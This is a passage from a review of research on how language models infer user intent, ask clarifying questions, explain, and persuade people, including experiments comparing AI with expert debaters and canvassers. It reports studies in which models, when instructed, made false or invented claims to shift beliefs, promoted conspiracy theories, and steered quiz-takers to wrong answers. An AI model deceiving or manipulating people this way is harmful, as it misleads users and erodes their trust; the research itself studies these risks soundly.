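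These results fit the persona selection model, but Marks and colleagues note that representations surviving from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones a model acquires later. If so, researchers will mostly find the human-like representations, even if the model also has others.

### Wanting praise or wanting criticism

*They Infer What You Meant* has the most direct test of purpose in this group. It studies what a user wants when sharing something they have made. Two messages might end with the same words about a finished birdhouse, but in one the user first says they are proud of it, and in the other that they want to hear about its flaws. Probes on six models told the two purposes apart perfectly, even with wordings they had not been trained on, while a classifier that counted words did no better than chance. On the two base models tested, the probes were right 99% of the time,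 so post-training was not necessary for these models to represent the difference.

The probes also worked, with 87% to 95% accuracy, when users only implied what they wanted, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. Counting words was 65% accurate, partly because messages about a birthday present sound warmer than messages about a portfolio. When a probe was trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones, its accuracy was 83% on one model and only 63% on another.

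The models did not always act on this information. Qwen 2.5 3B gave feedback to 35% of the users who only wanted recognition. Steering reduced this share to 2%. Two other models improved similarly, and the remaining three already gave little unwanted feedback.

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave feedback to 68% of users who asked for it and 43% of those who did not want it, so it responded to what users wanted, but not reliably.

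The steering results are also less specific than the probe results. On the two Qwen models, the same push nearly eliminated feedback for users who had explicitly asked for blunt criticism. The paper argues that the direction still represents what the user wants, because it is almost at right angles to a direction for giving feedback. But the estimate of that second direction came from fairly few replies. None of 48 random pushes of the same strength had as large an effect on Qwen 2.5 3B, though one came within a single reply out of 24. With another pair of purposes, wanting sympathy and wanting a solution, the probes still worked, but steering did no better than random pushes.

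## Explaining, asking and advising compared with human conversation

A model can represent what a user wants and still give the wrong kind of reply. Researchers can study the replies by cutting off a conversation between two people just before one of them speaks, then comparing what a model writes next with what the person said.

### "Oh, like a head girl?"

In an online English lesson, a student told her teacher that she was the leader of her class, which was like being the president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 responded that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility.

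The teacher's question is a grounding act, a turn that checks or signals shared understanding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds:

- A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, as the teacher's did.
- A follow-up question takes that meaning as understood and asks for more. One supporter, hearing that someone's friends were upset about her new job, asked whether she was happy about it.
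- An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding and does nothing else.

Putting "OK" in front of a question is a rough way to tell the two kinds apart. "OK, are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, but "OK, do you mean a head girl?" is a little odd.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three sources: online English lessons, emotional support chats and the charity appeals in PersuasionForGood. For every turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to roleplay a therapist. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. The table shows the percentage of messages that were each kind of grounding act.

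| | Teachers | GPT-3.5 as teacher | Supporters | GPT-3.5 as supporter | Persuaders | GPT-3.5 as persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 12.0 | 11.6 | 27.9 | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgements | 16.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Clarifying questions | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues summarise this by saying that, on average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gap varied widely, though, and as a teacher GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as people did. The shortfall in acknowledgements also depends on the definition, which counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. A message that said "I understand that feeling" and then added a paragraph of advice did not count. Unlike a plain "I see", such a reply doesn't simply let the other person go on talking, but it still signals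 understanding.

People don't always agree about when to ask, either. The researchers had pairs of therapists or counsellors write the next message in the same 50 emotional support conversations. Their agreement on whether to use each act was between 0.29 and 0.48, where 0 is chance. GPT-3.5's agreement with the original supporters was between 0 and 0.12. So a reply without a question isn't necessarily a mistake, but GPT-3.5 agreed with the supporters much less than the counsellors agreed with each other.

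### Did preference optimisation remove the questions?

To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B, saving ten copies of the model during supervised fine-tuning and ten during direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model's agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell for all three acts during DPO. They concluded that preference optimisation erodes grounding.

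They also found a plausible cause in the comparisons they used for DPO, where 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only one reply can tell that a question has not helped yet, but not how much it would have improved the next answer.

However, lower agreement does not necessarily mean fewer grounding acts. The table shows how often Mistral used each act in emotional support before and after DPO, along with figures for Llama 7B models that other researchers trained on human preferences.

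| | Supporters | Mistral, fine-tuned | Mistral, after DPO | Llama, base | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

In the Mistral pair, follow-up questions fell by a fifth, but acknowledgements rose by more than half, clarifying questions rose from almost none, and the total number of grounding acts went up. With Llama, only follow-up questions fell much. When the developers used the older reinforcement learning method instead of DPO, clarifying questions became slightly more common. In all three comparisons, preference optimisation reduced follow-up questions and made the model's choice of when to use each act less like a supporter's.

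DPO also explains less than half of the shortage of follow-up questions. Llama's base model, which had no post-training, already asked them about half as often as the supporters did, a gap of 12 percentage points. DPO widened that gap by about 4 points. The base model said "I see" and asked what somebody meant at close to human rates, so predicting text had taught it roughly how often people do these things. It had not learned to do them at the same moments as the supporters, since its agreement with them was between 0.14 and 0.23.

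Instructions change how often a model asks questions much more easily than they change when it asks them. After the researchers told GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts carefully, like a trained therapist, its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the supporters' 28%. Its agreement with the supporters on when to ask follow-up questions rose only to 0.26, and its agreement on when to ask clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance.

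These are all small or old models, and developers can also train in the other direction. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for asking useful clarifying questions, which raised its success rate by 80% over the base model's. Scoring a whole conversation by its outcome can reward a question that scoring a single reply would penalise. But more questions are not always better, because a model can waste the user's time before working out what they want. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that also scores how efficiently a model asks, reports that the most accurate models were not always the best at asking.

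### Real users and real assistants

In the 2023 experiment, models had to continue conversations that people had started. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead examines logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. It reports that people were three times as likely as models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

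These ratios compare users with assistants, who have different roles, much as a customer in a shop asks more questions than the clerk. A third collection, MultiWOZ, allows a fairer comparison because a person plays the assistant. These human assistants clarified something in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. The logs therefore do not show that models clarify less than human assistants. The comparison is still imperfect, because someone booking a train in MultiWOZ usually has a clearer request than someone asking a chatbot for help with a difficult friend.

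The model assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models and 3% with people. Both gaps are what we would expect if models guess what a user wants and cover several possibilities instead of asking, though the differences between the tasks could explain some of the effect.

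In the ChatGPT logs, users were also more likely to correct or repeat something if their previous message had done so. The chance was 12% at the start and 30% after such a message. An early misunderstanding may make later ones more likely, or some requests may be hard to get right.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from the opening messages in these logs. A model passes if it asks a clarifying or follow-up question where one is needed and otherwise just answers. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They nearly always answered directly when that was right, but when a question was needed, they asked the appropriate one only about 2% of the time.

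The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem. A small model labelled which messages needed a question by predicting what the user would do next, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance (0.61 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5). One message labelled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", to which a list of common causes is a good reply. Another is "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon or from somebody editing a photograph. A model that almost never asks will get messages like the second one wrong. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models also tended to answer too early, and that their decisions got worse as conversations became longer.

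### A basket called the scary rodent

A model can also confirm too much. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs play a matching game with pictures of baskets. One player, the director, saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them by text message. The other, the matcher, had to pick those 12 out of 16 and put them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time.

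The baskets have no obvious names, so people invented some. One pair tried several descriptions of one basket in the first two rounds, then settled on "scary rodent". Across 32 human pairs, accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% while the conversations got shorter. Among pairs of GPT-5.2 models, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. The models used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. After placing a basket, a human matcher typically wrote "got it", while GPT-5.2 repeated the director's whole description, including details such as the two small handles near the rim.

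Accuracy fell most when GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, starting at 85% and dropping by about 15 percentage points a round. Some matchers asked clarifying questions but appeared to give up when the answers didn't help.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of being able to build common ground, the knowledge that both players know they share. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence for this conclusion. They ran the model with reasoning turned off, and some of its mistakes came from describing the baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to keep track of the task. When they turned reasoning on, they tested only one or two pairs of GPT-5.2 at each setting, but those pairs scored between 92% and 100% in the last round.

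The wordiness is better evidence, because it remained with reasoning on. Repeating a description is useful when it is unclear which basket the director means, but much less useful after the matcher has found the same basket three times. The prompt told the models to be concise and to confirm when necessary. They also confirmed when it was unnecessary, so they were producing the usual form of a grounding act without adjusting it to their partner's needs.

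### What answering a question does to a user

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants are asking clarifying questions more and more often, and describes an experiment testing how these questions affect the people who answer them.

In the experiment, 180 people faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half went straight to the assistant's reply. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement still visible on the screen. In one case, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the user would rather install it herself or have someone do it, then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

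| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a faulty reply when the fault was in something the assistant had asked about, and 43% did when it was in another part of the decision. That 43% is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions, so most of the extra mistakes were on topics the assistant had asked about. People who had discussed installation with the assistant, for example, may have assumed that it had covered everything about installation.

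The experiment cannot rule out another explanation. The replies followed people's answers, so the parts the questions had covered also suited people better. Some of the extra acceptance was clearly reasonable, since people who had already stated their preferences had less reason to ask for changes. The researchers had also prepared the questions and replies in advance, so the results don't show how well a model chooses its questions.

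In Austin's terms, asking a user for information can have the further effect of reassuring them, even if the assistant does not use the answer well. A model that learns to ask more questions because users like them might therefore become more trusted without understanding users any better.

### Explaining to someone in particular

To explain something well, a speaker has to estimate what the listener already knows. Experts often overestimate what beginners know and overlook their misconceptions, a problem that education researchers call the expert blind spot. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) gives two reasons to expect the same problem in models: experts wrote most of the explanations in their training text, and post-training rewards answers that people rate highly. The paper tests whether a model that reasons aloud as a beginner sounds like one, and its subtitle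 describes the result as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

*ELI-Why* (2025) tested explanations written by language models. In its user studies, GPT-4 struggled to write for readers with a given level of education, and its explanations were not informative enough, especially for advanced learners. Automatic measures showed that several families of models often wrote about equally complex explanations for different school grades. The models could follow an instruction to explain something, but they adapted only weakly to the stated audience.

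A tutor usually has a particular student's mistake to work with, which is a more specific guide to the listener than a level of education. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compares expert tutors' replies to such mistakes with replies by GPT-4o. GPT-4o had no guidance in one condition, and in another it followed a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. In others, it followed guidance that a model had written, sometimes after reading real tutoring conversations. The title refers to the possibility that a model can describe what good tutors do better than the tutors can in interviews. If a model can do this, tutoring transcripts contain information about good explanation that the tutors could not have put into words, which would support Andreas's view that text carries traces of its writers' unstated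 aims.

### Explanations that people follow

An explanation that suits its reader may not help the reader decide. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

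The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. But people who read neutral explanations followed GPT-4o's predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the predictions. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed correct ones, which may explain why their accuracy did not improve.

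This makes sense because GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time and argued for its predictions whether or not they were correct. Reasons help a reader catch mistakes only if the reasons are noticeably weaker when the conclusion is wrong.

People followed GPT-4o no more after reading its extremely persuasive explanations than after reading its neutral ones, and they took longer to decide. Text analysis confirmed that GPT-4o had changed its style as instructed, adding exaggerated and manipulative language. The neutral explanations persuaded people somewhat, even though GPT-4o had not been told to make them persuasive. Marusich and colleagues did not include explanations written by people, who might also argue convincingly for wrong predictions.

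### When giving reasons counts as persuasion

Advice usually comes with reasons too. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques without being asked to. They turned 40 Reddit posts into short questions, ten each from forums on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations. A model playing a user put these questions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and responded to their answers in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then labelled each reply, including its own, with up to three techniques from a list of 40. It did the same for 372 of the most popular human comments on the original posts.

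Gemini found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies by models, compared with 63.4% of the Reddit comments. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the comments. The models framed things in a particular light in 34% of their replies, compared with about 5% of the comments. Reddit users used negative emotions and personal stories more often, and only they made threats. The models offered encouragement in 53% of their replies on mental health, compared with 20% overall.

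The list of techniques is very broad, so using them often doesn't mean that models are constantly trying to change people's minds. The instructions to Gemini, for example, label an account of how nicotine patches gradually reduce a smoker's cravings as a logical appeal, because the speaker explains the reasoning step by step. By that standard, a chemist who tells a customer how a medicine works is persuading him. In one of the four forums, people ask for simple explanations, such as why so many people now have trouble with gluten. A model could hardly answer that question without giving reasons, and models made logical appeals more often in this forum (82%) than in the other three.

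Encouragement and sympathy also count. In an example at the start of the paper, a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments and that nobody understands. The model replies that the student is not alone, since over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. Poungpeth and colleagues call this social proof, which means pointing out that many other people do or believe something. The reply seems at least as likely to be an attempt to comfort someone who feels alone.

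Gemini's labels were not very reliable. In a check against human annotators, its precision was 58% on models' replies and 61% on Reddit comments, which suggests that about four in ten of its labels were wrong. These errors matter more for comparisons between particular techniques than for the claim that nearly every reply contains some technique.

Reddit is also an odd standard for advice. Someone commenting on a political news story may be joking with other readers rather than advising anyone, and may write only one line. A chatbot's reply is usually longer, so it has more room for reasons and encouragement. Human experts answering the same questions in private would be a better comparison. Another problem is that the simulated users had no beliefs or decisions that anyone could measure before and after the conversation. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a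 message does not show that the message is persuasive.

A second comparison in the same paper is more informative because it uses the same list and annotator for both sets of replies. The researchers also ran the conversations with an instruction to convince the user that the answer was correct. Logical appeals rose to 77% of replies, framing rose by 18 percentage points, and attempts to get users to reflect for themselves fell from 21% of replies to 4%. So the models wrote differently when told to persuade, and they more often left users room to make up their own minds when giving ordinary advice.

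## Experiments on persuading people

To find out whether models persuade people, and not just whether they use persuasive techniques, researchers have to measure what listeners think or do.

### How to measure a change of mind

Most of these experiments follow one design. People rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. A computer assigns each person at random to a persuader or to a control conversation about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. In its simplest form, the effect is

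average rating after persuasion − average rating after the control conversation.

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 50, and the ratings rise to 62 after persuasion and to 52 after a chat about gardening. The effect of persuasion is 10 points, not 12, because ratings rose by 2 points even without any arguments. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss politics with an AI may be unusually easy to persuade. A 10-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of the listeners changed sides.

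### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled persuader. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Three concerned ten UK policies, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

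| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
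| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the policies by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During the coaching that followed, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

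Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more facts, but it raised their effect by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.) If the debaters gained only 1 point, about half of the narrowing came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

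Some of the rules favoured the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Human persuaders might also do better face to face, or with listeners who already trust them.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

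### What slowing the AI down shows

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main reason is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI made about 37 claims at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Slowing the AI down also lowered listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

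The speed limit is good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write. It is weaker evidence that the advantage depends on the number of claims, because the slow AI also wrote fewer words and kept people waiting. In a statistical model that included the number of claims and the number of words, claims predicted persuasion better, but nobody varied the number of claims while holding the number of words fixed.

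The tie is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slow AI made 12 claims and did no better. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have had more effect, perhaps because they picked claims that suited the listener.

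The AI's instructions told it to persuade people with facts, so it had not worked out that strategy for itself. The strategy came from an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Asking about the listener's views before arguing and appealing to the listener's moral values both worked less well than using no particular strategy.

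The later comparison with debaters therefore measures how well models carry out a strategy that researchers chose for them, while the human persuaders had to choose their own. But the 8.3 points show that models can persuade people without being told how.

### Which kinds of rhetoric predict success

Claim density doesn't measure how a persuader words an argument. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores texts on 15 rhetorical features, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, mostly by counting words and phrases from lists. It tests whether these scores predict success in four collections of arguments.

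The scores worked best for predicting which of two arguments people had judged more convincing. In one collection of such pairs, a simple classifier was right 78% of the time. In another collection, where researchers had measured people's attitudes before and after they read an argument, the classifier was right only 53% of the time. About a third of those cases counted as successful persuasion, so always predicting failure would have been right about 67% of the time. Predicting one reader's response is harder than comparing two arguments on the same topic, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an argument that sounds convincing will change minds.

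Evidence was the most consistent predictor of success across debate topics, which fits the results on claim density, but its effect was clearly positive in only two of the four collections. Words that make the logic of an argument explicit, such as "because" and "therefore", clearly helped in only one. Language meant to engage the reader, such as "you" and rhetorical questions, was associated with failure in all four. The effects of other features depended on the subject. Stressing consequences, for example, was associated with success in a debate about fathers and with failure in one about who founded Singapore.

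Confident wording may have helped AI persuade people better than humans did in one experiment, but it cannot be the general explanation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz, with money at stake for both sides. People chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally", which seemed to explain part of its lead. But in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

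### Getting people to act

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

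The AI's effect was therefore more than three times the canvassers', but this ratio compares the increases in giving, not the total amounts people gave. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain. Most of it came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

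The researchers again supplied the strategy, which was to explain what individual donations achieve. That strategy came from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with the models raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

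Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, adding 16.2 points to the signature rate. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points. A prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies added the most, 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas attitudes changed mainly among those who did not.

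Rhetorical Structure Theory similarly separates Evidence, which is meant to influence belief, from Motivation and Enablement, which are meant to influence action. The petition results suggest that influencing belief and influencing action are different tasks, and that models can do both. They are weaker evidence that models can identify which task a situation calls for, because the model that could choose its own strategy did only slightly better than the best single strategy, and the researchers had written the list it chose from.

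### Whether the claims are true

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

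The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. Telling a Llama model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. But listeners did little to discourage falsehoods. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

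Falsehoods matter more to persuasion when the truth offers little support for a claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. They included no control conversation because earlier work had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

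| GPT-4o's instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Clearly false claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 23% |
| Use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 6% |

Most of the policies in the other experiments have true arguments on both sides, so a persuader loses little by being accurate. Nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, so an accurate persuader had much less to say for them. The results also show that GPT-4o could identify many of its false claims, since it mostly stopped making them when told to, and that it had been choosing claims partly for their effect on people. Newer models may refuse the task, as GPT-5.2 nearly always did.

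People can also learn to distrust a persuader. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude got people to choose a wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. But Claude's success at misleading people fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the human persuaders' success did not. After confidently rejecting a wrong answer from Claude, people followed 60.5% of its later recommendations, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Rejecting a wrong answer from a human persuader made no clear difference.

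### When the listener's mind is hidden

All these persuaders could succeed by making good general arguments. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which such arguments are useless. There are three proposals, and each can affect three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener doesn't know four of them and starts out preferring C.

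Suppose the listener likes safety and fast development. If he learns that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe, he will switch to A. But if the persuader also mentions the advantages of B, the listener will choose B instead. To get him to choose A, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others. Which facts these are depends on what the listener already knows and values.

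The persuader could see this information in half of the games and had to find it out by asking in the rest. The listener was a simple program that always made the best choice given what it knew, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and human persuaders succeeded.

| Listener | Listener's mind | o3 | People |
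|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

In the last two rows combined, o3 succeeded 66% of the time with real opinions, compared with 45% for people. That lead comes mostly from the games in which the listener's mind was shown. When it was hidden, o3's lead could easily be due to chance, and o3 had only 41 conversations in the whole experiment.

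When the program's mind was hidden, o3 did about as well as someone revealing facts at random. A persuader who reveals *n* random facts, possibly repeating some, wins with a probability of

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both necessary ones. Their product is highest, at 7.5%, when six facts are revealed. In these games, o3 revealed 5.3 facts on average and won 6% of the time. People revealed 2.5 facts after asking 6.1 questions. The model asked 4.7 questions, but it either asked the wrong ones or made poor use of the answers.

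The player must first find out what the listener knows and wants, and then work out what to tell them. When the listener was a program, o3 was far worse than people at the first step and far better at the second. Human listeners make the first step easier because they volunteer information, as Grice's cooperative principle would predict. They can also change their minds about what they value, which the program never did.

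Moore and colleagues checked how much this flexibility mattered by calculating what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a real person. When people had their own values, o3 persuaded 66% of them, but the same facts would have persuaded the program only 12% of the time. Human persuaders succeeded with 45% of people and would have persuaded the program 4% of the time. Neither o3 nor the human persuaders usually succeeded by revealing exactly the right facts.

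Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive strategies, while people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause choices. They acknowledge that poor planning or record-keeping could also explain why o3 failed when it had to learn the listener's beliefs and desires by asking questions. Association alone doesn't easily explain why o3 succeeded when it was shown those beliefs and desires, because it still had to work out how particular facts would change a particular listener's choice.

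### Choosing what to reveal

Economists have a theory of how a persuader can influence even a perfectly rational listener by choosing what to reveal. It is called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose that 30% of a shop's second-hand kettles are good, and that a customer will buy one only if it has at least an even chance of being good. If the seller reveals nothing, he sells none. If he reveals everything, he sells the 30% that are good. But suppose he promises to put a "recommended" label on every good kettle and on three in seven of the bad ones. Good and bad kettles then each make up 30% of the stock with a label, so

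P(good | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 50%.

The customer will buy any recommended kettle, and the seller can sell 60% of his stock. He does better by revealing part of the truth than by revealing all or none of it, even though the customer knows exactly how he uses the labels.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses this theory to design conversations in which one model tries to change another's position on a disputed claim. On a scale from 1 to 7, DeepSeek-R1 shifted a small Llama model's position by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. A 3-billion-parameter model shifted its listener's position by 0.21 points over three rounds, and by 0.38 points after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for such shifts. The training also made the model more persuasive to two other listeners, so it had learned more than how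 to exploit one listener's weaknesses.

This is only weak evidence of strategic disclosure. Cheng and You measured it mainly by how much a model's messages differed from one another, but messages can also differ because the model is moving on to its next argument. The most common strategies were citing evidence, showing credibility and stressing consequences, none of which requires holding anything back. The listeners were also language models. A panel of 45 people found their changes of position reasonable, but the size of those changes depended heavily on which model was listening. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved a Mistral model by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved the Llama model.

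### Many arguments, or the right ones

The best-supported conclusion is that models have learned a very large number of relevant arguments and can produce them quickly. Tailoring the arguments to the listener seems to add little. In the 2025 experiments, some models received the listener's initial rating and reasons, and some also received details such as age and political party. This information made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average.

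Another result from those experiments allows for a larger effect of tailoring. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance. This may be because the model could respond to what people said, or because it could write much more in a conversation.

Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment did not make them significantly more persuasive. Persuasion did improve when a reward model picked each reply from at least 12 candidates, based on how far it predicted each would change the listener's mind. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only about one claim per conversation. The researchers estimate that each claim goes with a gain of 0.3 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have favoured replies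 that would work on anyone or, since it could see the conversation so far, replies that suited the particular listener.

Models therefore appear to have acquired both abilities, but not equally. They can supply arguments better than expert debaters can when typing. They can also plan for a particular listener, at least when told what the listener knows and wants. There is much less evidence that they can find this out themselves, though ordinary persuasion seldom requires it because most listeners are willing to say what they think. In all of these experiments, researchers told the model what to persuade people of, so the results cannot show whether a model would try to persuade anyone without being told to.

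## Bargaining games

In a bargaining game, each side tries to persuade the other, and when price is the only issue, any gain for one side is a loss for the other. These games therefore test whether a model can use words to reach an assigned goal when the other side resists. They are also easy to score, because the researchers set the goals and know what each deal is worth to both sides.

### Two limits and the gap between them

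Suppose a baker is selling an old dough mixer to a café owner. He will accept £60 or more, and she will pay up to £100. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would still accept. The £40 gap between them is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60, so a price of £70 gives her £30 and him £10.

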